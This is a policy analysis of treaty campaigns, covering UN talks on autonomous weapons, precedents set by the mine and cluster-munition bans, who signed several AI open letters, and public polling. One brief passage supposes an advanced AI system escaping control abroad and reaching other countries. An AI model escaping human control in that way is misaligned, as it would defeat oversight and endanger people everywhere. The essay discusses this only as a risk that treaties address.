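Rights and disarmament organisations launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013, ten years before the AI treaty open letter. The coalition wants a treaty on autonomous weapon systems and has got further than any campaign on frontier AI. It counts 130 countries that support binding rules. In September 2026 governments agreed on a list of elements for a possible instrument, but they have not yet authorised treaty negotiations.

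### Two bans and rules for the rest

The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, and many governments want the same combination of bans and restrictions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Human Rights Watch, a rights organisation based in New York, helped to found the coalition.

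Governments in the UN talks also combine prohibitions with rules, but their prohibitions are narrower. They would ban weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Using such weapons is already illegal, so this ban would mostly confirm existing law. A ban on targeting people would be new. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that governments had not addressed it.

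Under the campaign's proposal, a border gun that fires at any human shape would be illegal. A munition that recognises tanks would be regulated instead, although it would kill the crew. The distinction is defensible because a tank is a military object wherever it is, whereas a person may be a civilian, badly wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC (2026) would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which include tanks but not a bridge or lorry that an army is using.

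Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. This is possible, since a machine does not panic and might hit fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. But armies publish little evidence that outsiders could use to check this, and a more accurate weapon could still kill a soldier whose surrender it cannot recognise.

### Meaningful human control in three weapons

No treaty defines "meaningful human control". *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), lists some practical measures. States would limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. Commanders would have to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and switch it off in time, and the weapon could not significantly change its own mission.

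Anti-missile systems on warships are already fully autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view five kilometres away arrives in under 17 seconds, so a sailor can't realistically approve each shot. Instead, the crew decides when to switch the system on and can stop it, and the system fires only at fast incoming objects near the ship. In open sea this is a reasonable form of meaningful control.

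The same technology is more dangerous in a crowded sky. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Crews had only seconds to question the computer's output, so their formal control may have meant little in practice. The GGE's draft addresses this with measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

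A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. If an operator watches the video and chooses what to hit, a human is in control. Israel's Harpy, by contrast, searches for radar signals and attacks the source by itself. Radars are a narrow and mostly military class of target, so whether a human has meaningful control over the Harpy depends on the mission.

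Suppose a munition that searches for radars flies at 150 kilometres an hour and scans a strip two kilometres wide. In six hours it covers 1,800 square kilometres, more than the area of Greater London. No commander can know what is next to every radar in an area that large, or what will have moved there by the fifth hour. It is much easier to know what is near a known air-defence site during a 20-minute flight. A treaty therefore needs to limit flight time and search area rather than ban the weapon outright, which would also ban its controlled uses.

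In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link to a drone in the last few hundred metres of its flight, so developers have added software that steers it the rest of the way. In one version, the pilot marks a particular vehicle and the software follows it. In another, the pilot sends the drone towards a village and the software attacks the first vehicle it recognises.

The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained what the definition covers on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It covers a system that selects on its own which objects in a class to attack. It apparently does not cover a system if personnel have identified the target or a particular group of targets, such as one formation. The definition also depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose. A drone that can operate in either mode would therefore be an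 autonomous weapon even if its pilot always chose the target.

The second version fits within the draft's limits on scale, since it flies alone for a few seconds, over a small area, and attacks once. But nobody has checked that the vehicle is military, so in a village with civilians these limits do not amount to meaningful control. Even the first version can become the second. If the marked vehicle passes behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the wrong one.

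These cases help explain why diplomats moved towards the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that most states endorsed the phrase in 2025 but disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC thought that humanitarian law already implied such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance, not a legal requirement. Stop Killer Robots worried that the focus on legal compliance would push aside the broader principle of human control.

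### Thirteen years of talks

Governments have held most of their discussions of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

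The group's mandates show how slowly the talks advanced. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records the early decisions, and United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) give the wording of the next two.

| Year | What the parties authorised |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Informal meetings "to discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2016 | A formal group of governmental experts to build on those meetings |
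| 2021 | The group should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | The group should "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", whatever its legal nature |
| 2026 | The group should develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form |

A single state cannot block a resolution in the UN General Assembly. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted its second resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, where officials from 96 countries discussed issues mostly left out of the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, such as police use and the spread of these weapons to armed groups.

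The next resolution, in 2025, asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, where the Assembly handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These votes are strong evidence of what most governments want, but they did not start negotiations. That is an important warning for the organisers of the Global Call, whose examples of red lines include autonomous weapons, because they would be satisfied at first with a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations.

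UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric first appealed jointly in October 2023 for a treaty to be concluded by 2026. On 25 August 2026 they repeated the appeal, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans. By then they could only ask states to begin negotiating that November. They did not ask for a blanket ban, as the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* noted.

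### The elements of September 2026

The expert group formally adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, though delegates finished in the early hours of the next day because the chair had "stopped the clock" to let them work past the deadline. The report contains a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It also covers testing, training and accountability.

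Consensus had a price. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removed references to:

- design and development
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- international law other than humanitarian law

Traceability matters because investigators need a record of why a system attacked a particular target. The narrower legal scope leaves out human-rights law, which matters most for policing.

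The draft text also lost its limits on production. In the December 2025 draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and in den Bosch thought that "should" would weaken existing duties. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this. If only use is banned, armies can still own these weapons and must refrain from using them in wartime.

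The delegates also disagreed about the purpose of the text they had just accepted. Austria wanted it to serve as the basis for a binding protocol. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" only restated each state's existing obligations, and it insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots had wanted the work to lead to one. In March it had asked for the words "in addition to their legal obligations" to be deleted from the section on testing and training, so that the measures in that section could become legal duties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

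### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties review the convention every five years. Before the review conference of 16–20 November 2026, Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

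Russia and the United States, the two most important opponents, had made their positions clear by September, when the parties met to prepare the conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both preferred the forum in which they had a veto. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and called talks elsewhere counterproductive. The United States was more positive about the elements, particularly the definition, but wanted more expert work on how existing law applies. It asked for a mandate of several years and proposed that states share their practices voluntarily.

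The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a negotiating mandate for a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing The Guardian, describes Russia as delaying the talks and the United States as unwilling to support binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with these technologies, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

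The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument on the application of humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. The group will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties settled on a word that English-language reports translate as "develop" or "elaborate".

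Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026 but said the path to one was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who complained that states thought it was enough to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

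The campaign's verdict is more accurate. The expert group had already received a mandate to "elaborate" measures in 2021, and opponents can use the consensus rule in 2028 to block a binding instrument. But Nakamitsu was right that something had changed, because governments now have to write an instrument, not just discuss measures or list elements. A finished draft would be useful even if the CCW's parties rejected it, because willing states could adopt it elsewhere.

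It is less clear how many states would do so. Support seems to shrink as the commitment becomes more specific. In October, 163 states voted for the First Committee's resolution, and the campaign counted 130 that favoured a binding instrument. But by September, only 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations. Seventy of those were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership.

That majority matters because Article 8 of the convention offers a way around the consensus required at annual meetings. If most parties agree to a written proposal, the UN must convene a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. Panama suggested exploring this route, and Stop Killer Robots recommended it if the Review Conference failed. But the article also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so opponents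 would probably argue that they could still veto the protocol.

### How campaigners got bans on mines and cluster munitions

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions both followed failures in the same forum, the CCW. In May 1996 its parties tightened their rules on mines without banning them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to return and sign one by the end of 1997. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States withdrew when it could not get the exceptions it wanted. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

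Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. In November 2006, states at the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban on them, and three months later Norway started a separate process to negotiate one. In May 2008, 107 states meeting in Dublin adopted a convention banning them.

In both cases, willing states left soon after the talks had clearly failed. The outcome in November 2026 was less clear, and hesitant governments can reasonably say they are waiting for 2028. Two more years of work may therefore delay a separate treaty more than a complete breakdown would have. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Bruun and colleagues found that most states in 2025 still considered the CCW the best forum. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, India and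 Japan defended it by pointing out that the major powers take part.

Visible victims made the bans on landmines and cluster munitions politically possible. Surgeons who treated mine injuries could describe exactly what the weapon did, and in 2006 unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon gave fresh evidence of the harm cluster munitions do. Drones have many victims too, but outsiders often can't tell whether a person or software chose the target. Anews, a Turkish news site, notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack.

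Frontier AI has even fewer visible victims than autonomous weapons. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim, but it was a company, and the catastrophe that safety campaigners fear most has not happened. Visible victims are not essential to a ban, however, since states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely. It probably helped that few generals thought they needed such lasers, whereas many think they need autonomous drones and advanced AI.

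Having a clearly defined weapon to ban helped the negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty covers mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, a definition a soldier can apply by looking at the weapon. Cluster munitions were harder to define. The 2008 convention on them exempts munitions with fewer than ten heavy bomblets if each bomblet detects and attacks a single target and has features to destroy and deactivate itself. Its negotiators allowed these weapons partly because they pick out their own targets, which the negotiators thought was safer for civilians.

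A software update can add or remove autonomy, and the expert group took three years to agree on a working definition. Developers can likewise change what a frontier AI model does after training. Drafters of an AI treaty can count compute, though it is only a rough measure of danger, while the weapons negotiators have nothing comparable to count.

How much a treaty among willing states can achieve depends on who builds the technology. Dozens of countries had made mines, mines were cheap and armies could replace them, so each country that joined the mine ban removed a source of supply. Autonomous weapons fall between mines and frontier AI. The United States, Russia, Israel and India are investing in them, but Ukraine and many smaller producers can also build drones from commercial parts. Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a treaty that binds both would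 cover most of the field.

Compliance with the mine ban is fairly easy to observe because mines remain in the ground and injure people. Since 1999 the campaigners have published an annual report on who uses, makes and destroys them. A drone that attacked by itself looks the same afterwards as one that a pilot steered, so inspectors would need its software and records, which armies would be reluctant to hand over. Frontier AI might be easier to monitor than autonomous weapons, since large data centres are hard to hide.

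### Is the weapons campaign a model for frontier AI?

People who think the model fits can point to the effect of stigma on countries that stay outside a treaty. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991. It did not join the cluster munitions convention either, yet Textron, the last US manufacturer of the weapons, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. Many banks and pension funds had already excluded companies that made them. The rights groups that asked investors in September 2026 to stop financing frontier AI were trying to apply similar pressure.

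The weapons campaigns also show the value of sustained pressure. Stop Killer Robots has kept campaigning for 13 years, unlike the organisers of the 2023 treaty letter, and diplomats now have a text, a definition and a majority. Campaigners for an AI treaty can also learn from the choice of forum. If they accept a consensus rule at the start, they give every government with a leading developer a veto that may be very hard to remove later.

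The argument that the model is misleading is stronger, because it concerns what a treaty achieves when the most powerful states stay out. If a country gives up mines and clears its fields, its own farmers are safer whatever Russia or the United States does. The benefit grows with each state that joins, so an incomplete treaty is still worth having. But a country that gives up autonomous weapons mainly protects its enemies' soldiers and civilians, and gains little for its own people unless its enemies do the same.

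A country could ban all dangerous training and remain almost as exposed to the worst risks of frontier AI, since a system that escaped control abroad could still reach it. Even a treaty with 160 parties would not offer much protection if the two leading countries stayed out. This is an argument against measuring progress by the number of signatures, and a reason the test ban between Washington and Moscow may be a better model for limits on training than the mine ban.

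Stigma is also less likely to work. Cluster bombs have few buyers and no civilian use, so a bank loses little by refusing to finance them, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI models and governments expect economic growth from them. Stigma can fade when a country feels threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Mine Ban Treaty because of the danger from Russia. A treaty on mines could continue without five of its parties, but if the United States or China left a treaty on frontier AI, the other would probably leave too.

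A separate treaty among middle powers might still work if its members controlled something the leading countries needed. No signatory of the Mine Ban Treaty could have stopped the United States from making mines. But the Netherlands, whose diplomat chaired the weapons talks, is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the chip industry. These governments could make access to their products conditional on limits to AI training. They would face heavy American pressure not to, but they have more influence over frontier AI than Canada or Norway ever had over the weapons they helped to ban.

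## Who signed the letters, and what a signature shows

The AI letters list only people and organisations as signatories, whereas Stop Killer Robots can count governments among its supporters. The letters' organisers use the totals and the famous names to persuade governments that support is broad. The five best-known lists are hard to compare because they had different rules on who could sign, and organisers checked the names in different ways.

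| Letter | Count at or near launch | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | About 1,100 (March 2023) | More than 30,000 (mid-2023) |
| AI treaty letter | 12 prominent names, no total (30 October 2023) | – |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 people and 70 organisations (22 September 2025) | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations (30 July 2026) |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Over 50,000 (late October 2025) | 134,015 (17 June 2026) |
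| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 (28 July 2026) | 1,386 (November 2026) |

### What the numbers count

Anyone could sign the pause letter on a website, and the early list of signers included people who had not signed. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly denied signing. The Future of Life Institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each name. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has announced the signature publicly.

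The superintelligence statement's website, which is funded by Future of Life Institute co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also asks signers to assess one another. An algorithm uses their judgements to put the most notable names at the top. This is a sensible defence against fake signatures, but visitors first see the names that other signers find impressive, not a typical sample of the 134,015 signers.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines counts only prominent people in its headline figure, but it also publishes a much longer list of signers, which includes schoolteachers, students, a parish priest and an excavator operator. Its launch announcement counted ten Nobel laureates, and its website later counted 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The increase does not mean that five more Nobel laureates signed, because the later figure also includes Turing Award winners.

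*Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of frontier AI companies, which limited how many people could sign. It gained 190 names in its first five days and only about 60 in the following three months, although Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown during those months. Most employees willing to sign had probably done so in the first week.

Adding the five totals together would also count some people more than once. Yoshua Bengio signed four of the letters and was not eligible for the fifth because he is a university professor. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed the treaty letter, the Global Call and *Pacing the Frontier*. The heads of ControlAI, PauseAI US, the Existential Risk Observatory and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all signed the Global Call. Part of the support therefore comes from a fairly small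 network of people who also run the campaigns.

### Scientists, politicians and company staff

AI scientists are the core of every list of signers. *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* names Bengio among the treaty letter's best-known signers, along with Bart Selman, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Luke Muehlhauser, then a member of Anthropic's board. Of the twelve, the press release describes only Geoffrey Odlum, the former US diplomat, as having worked on treaties.

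The Global Call's organisers sought signers further outside computer science, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia; the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Ahmet Üzümcü's signature is perhaps the most informative, because he ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states under a treaty, and so knows what verification involves. The signature of a Nobel laureate in economics or chemistry is weaker evidence that a ban on dangerous AI behaviour could work.

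Most of the prominent politicians who signed the call have left office. They can therefore speak freely, without having to defend a national position, but they cannot commit a state. The few serving politicians and officials on the longer list, including several members of the European Parliament and the Brazilian foreign ministry's technology ambassador, Eugenio Garcia, signed as individuals.

The superintelligence statement drew signers from the widest political range. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and cited five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. This range helps a campaign that needs votes in a divided Congress. It also suggests that signers had different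 reasons for signing, since people who disagree on most other issues are unlikely to want the same institutions to enforce a ban.

Heads of AI companies have been much more selective. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the leaders of all the major companies signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk, which proposed no restrictions. Elon Musk was the only one to sign the pause letter, and none had signed the superintelligence statement by October 2025. Amodei then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government for tools but asks nothing of his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI was not among the prominent signers at launch. On this record, company heads sign when the text requires little of them. Senior staff are somewhat bolder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed the Global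 Call, which asks for enforced prohibitions, though it names none that their companies would have to obey.

*Pacing the Frontier* is the only list for which outsiders can estimate what share of eligible people signed. At launch, it had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else. Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared slightly higher counts from that evening with LinkedIn's staff numbers. He estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees had signed, as had 3.3% of about 10,500 at OpenAI and 1.9% of about 10,200 at Google DeepMind.

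The Google figure is probably too high, because the signers include staff from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. About 96% of the staff at the three companies had not signed on the first day, but many had not seen the letter and others work in sales or recruitment, so this does not show that they opposed it. Mowshowitz pointed out that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed, which matters because senior researchers are harder to replace than recruiters.

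### Missing countries and companies

The Global Call's homepage shows about 65 people. Three lead or work for African institutions and several are Latin American, but none is based in India, Japan, South Korea or Russia. The longer list includes signers from India, Japan and South Korea, mostly academics and professionals. It also has many European signers, especially French ones, probably because the lead organisation is in Paris.

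*Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort, but more than 98% of its signers at launch worked for four American companies. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. No Chinese company was among the main employers either. This is a serious gap, because several signers said competition with China was why American companies could not slow down alone. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that coordination between American laboratories might be straightforward and that a geopolitical race with China was the much larger threat.

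China is better represented on the other lists than critics of a treaty tend to assume. Yi Zeng, who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI, signed the treaty letter. He also signed the Global Call, along with the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a leading scholar of AI policy. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance signed as organisations.

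Z.ai, a large Chinese developer based in Beijing that makes the GLM family of language models, signed the Global Call as a company, formally endorsing an international agreement on red lines. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, did not sign as companies, although some of their employees signed it.

The Chinese signatures are evidence that Chinese experts share the concern and can say so publicly, which they would be unlikely to do if Beijing strongly objected. They are weaker evidence about the government, because the prominent Chinese signers are professors and heads of institutes, not serving officials. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are also absent from the list of organisations.

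### Agreement, concern, commitment and action

A signature can mean that a person agrees with the text, or only that they worry about the subject. It can also commit an institution, if the signer has authority to sign on its behalf, or show that the signer is prepared to act. Campaigners often present a list of signatures as if it proved all four.

Interviews provide the best evidence of how agreeing with a letter differs from being concerned about AI. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, approached the first hundred signers of the pause letter. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports the views of those who agreed to take part. Each participant approved the account of what they had said. Many did not expect a six-month pause to happen, and relatively few saw AI as an imminent threat to humanity. More worried that companies were racing to release products without studying the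 risks, and some mainly wanted to draw the attention of the public and regulators.

The students approached 100 people but interviewed fewer, and early signers who answer students' questions may differ from the 30,000 who came later. The study therefore cannot show what share of all signers wanted a pause, but it does show that some people signed a demand they did not expect anyone to meet. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, went further, writing after he signed that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

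The 70 comments that signers attached to *Pacing the Frontier* at launch show a similar range of views. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he feared that companies would capture their regulators and did not trust governments with such a powerful technology. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what deliberate pacing meant. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. By contrast, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for immediate binding regulation, which the letter does not ask for, and her colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" to build systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

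The text is short enough that all of these people can honestly agree with it. They would probably stop agreeing once a treaty was being drafted, because Moore and Surraco would give a negotiator opposite instructions on whether American companies should accept limits before anyone else does.

Institutional commitment is the easiest of the four to check. Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* stated that they were signing in a personal capacity, and signers can also change employers. Dan Mossing appears on the Global Call's list as an OpenAI researcher and on the 2026 list at Anthropic. The director general of Reporters Without Borders signed the Global Call, but his organisation did not. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* in official statements, so campaigners can fairly hold both companies to its request. The request is only for tools, so neither company has promised to use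 them.

Willingness to act is hardest to judge in employees who sign and then go back to work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, that this has significantly increased the rate of progress, and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down. His team's job is to build the next model. According to the letter, one company gains nothing by slowing alone, and someone who believes that can consistently keep working while asking for a rule that binds everyone. But someone who would oppose the rule once it arrived could behave the same way, so the signature doesn't show whether a signer would support it.

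At launch, 267 signers, more than a fifth of the total, were anonymous. An anonymous signature doesn't improve the signer's reputation, so it may well be sincere, but nobody can later hold the signer to a promise.

Some signers' later actions are clearer evidence of their views. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and had launched his own AI company by July. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and resigned in September 2026, before his shares in the company had vested. Nolan (2026) reported the public warning he gave when he resigned in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. His resignation is much stronger evidence of conviction than his signature, because it cost him money. However, a few resignations do not change a company's plans.

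Companies have also acted, though not because of a letter. According to Axios, Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. The 2023 signers had failed to secure a pause in six months, but a security failure inside the company led to one within days.

Signatures may also affect behaviour in a way that none of the four meanings covers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary, meaning that everybody knows this and knows that everybody else knows it. An engineer who privately wants a slowdown may assume that rivals would never agree. A public list with names from four competing companies corrects that assumption. This seems to be the best argument for signing, and it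 holds even if signers disagree about the details. To have the same effect between countries, the list would need names from Chinese laboratories.

### Letters on the other side

Opponents of the campaigns have also collected signatures. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, published a letter with more than 1,370 signers, most of them in Britain. They included company founders, chief executives and academics. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes their claim that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity" and will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. BCS thought the pause letter's demand was unrealistic and helped bad actors.

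The BCS letter's signers wanted a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong rules, and thought Britain could lead by setting professional standards for people who work in AI. BCS has an interest in this because it works on professional standards. A person who agrees with this letter could also support the treaty letter's demand for international cooperation, but not its claim that AI poses catastrophic risks.

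The BCS letter had slightly more signers than the pause letter had in its first days, and nearly as many as *Pacing the Frontier* has now. These similar totals don't make the lists equivalent as evidence, because the signers know different things. An IT manager may understand better than a frontier researcher how organisations misuse software, but the researcher has seen unreleased models. Neither list is free of interests, and the researcher has shares in a company whose value depends on people believing that its technology is powerful.

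The second opposing letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, came from companies. Microsoft organised it in July 2026, and the 235 signers included Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Willison read it as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting models whose weights anyone can download. The companies argued that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Outsiders, they said, can examine open models and repair their weaknesses. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

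The argument about outside scrutiny is good for ordinary software flaws but weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody can recall a file after others have copied it. The signers also have a clear commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. But a company's signature on a policy letter commits the company more clearly than its chief scientist's personal signature would, and 235 companies with lobbyists probably have more influence in Washington than 1,386 employees.

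The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described *Pacing the Frontier* as coming days after the same laboratories had championed openness. This is true of OpenAI, which had signed the open-weights letter, but not of Anthropic, which didn't sign it and published its own position three days later. In that statement, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. One employee each of Microsoft and Amazon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in the same week that their employers' letter was circulating, which shows that employees' positions can differ from their company's.

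### What polls add

Signers are self-selected, so even a very long list is weak evidence of public opinion. If all 134,015 signers of the superintelligence statement were American, they would be about 0.05% of American adults. A poll of a thousand people is a much better guide to majority opinion if the sample is representative and the question is fair.

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter appeared, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% were in favour. Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing profound risks. The question included no reason to oppose a pause, which probably raised support.

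The organisers of the treaty letter cited a nine-country poll, commissioned by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in support of a treaty. In every country, most people shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI and its misuse in cyberattacks and bioweapons, but sharing those concerns does not necessarily mean supporting a treaty.

The newest poll came with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. The campaign's pollsters questioned 1,004 likely American voters through web panels and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. The Future of Life Institute, which coordinated the declaration, had found 64% support for a similar position in its own 2025 polling.

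A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Web panels are not random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger, but not nearly large enough to turn 69% into a minority. The wording of the questions is a bigger concern. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, pollsters showed voters pairs of opposing statements and asked which they preferred. In one pair, 80% chose a statement about keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, clear limits and corporate accountability, and 10% chose the alternative. The first statement combines several popular ideas, so a voter who cares only about corporate accountability would choose it, and the campaign could then count that voter as a supporter of limits on AI.

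"Until proven safe" has a similar effect. Few people would say they want an unsafe superintelligence, and the phrase leaves out that nobody knows how to prove one safe, so the ban might last for decades. A choice between two short statements also doesn't test whether people would still want a prohibition if China refused to join, or if it delayed a medicine they needed. A government would raise these objections in a debate about a treaty.

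Even with generous allowance for the polls' wording and sponsors, Americans seem clearly more cautious about AI than their government's policy under Trump. The polls are evidence against one criticism of the letters, that only an alarmed elite wants restrictions. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly people feel, because answering a question takes seconds and most voters choose their representatives for other reasons. Signers, by contrast, took some trouble to make their views public, and a campaign can ask them to write to a legislator or come to a hearing, which it cannot ask of anonymous poll respondents.

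The American polls cover only one of the two countries whose consent to a treaty matters most, and none of the surveys described here asked whether people wanted their government to accept a binding treaty with international inspections.

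## The argument for a treaty and the objections to it

Most campaigns for a treaty on frontier AI rely on an argument with five premises, each of which appears in at least one campaign text:

1. Some AI risks cross borders and could do irreversible harm. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give this as the main purpose of red lines. Scher goes further, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.
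2. No company or state will stop for long while its rivals continue. PauseAI gives this as its reason for wanting a global pause.
3. Only binding international rules can change that. The Global Call's organisers want a treaty so that companies cannot escape regulation by moving to a laxer country.
4. Outsiders can check whether states and companies comply. PauseAI lists chip tracking, energy monitoring and data-centre inspections among the methods.
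5. The states that matter can agree in time. The Global Call's organisers point to the nuclear and biological weapons treaties that rivals negotiated during the Cold War.

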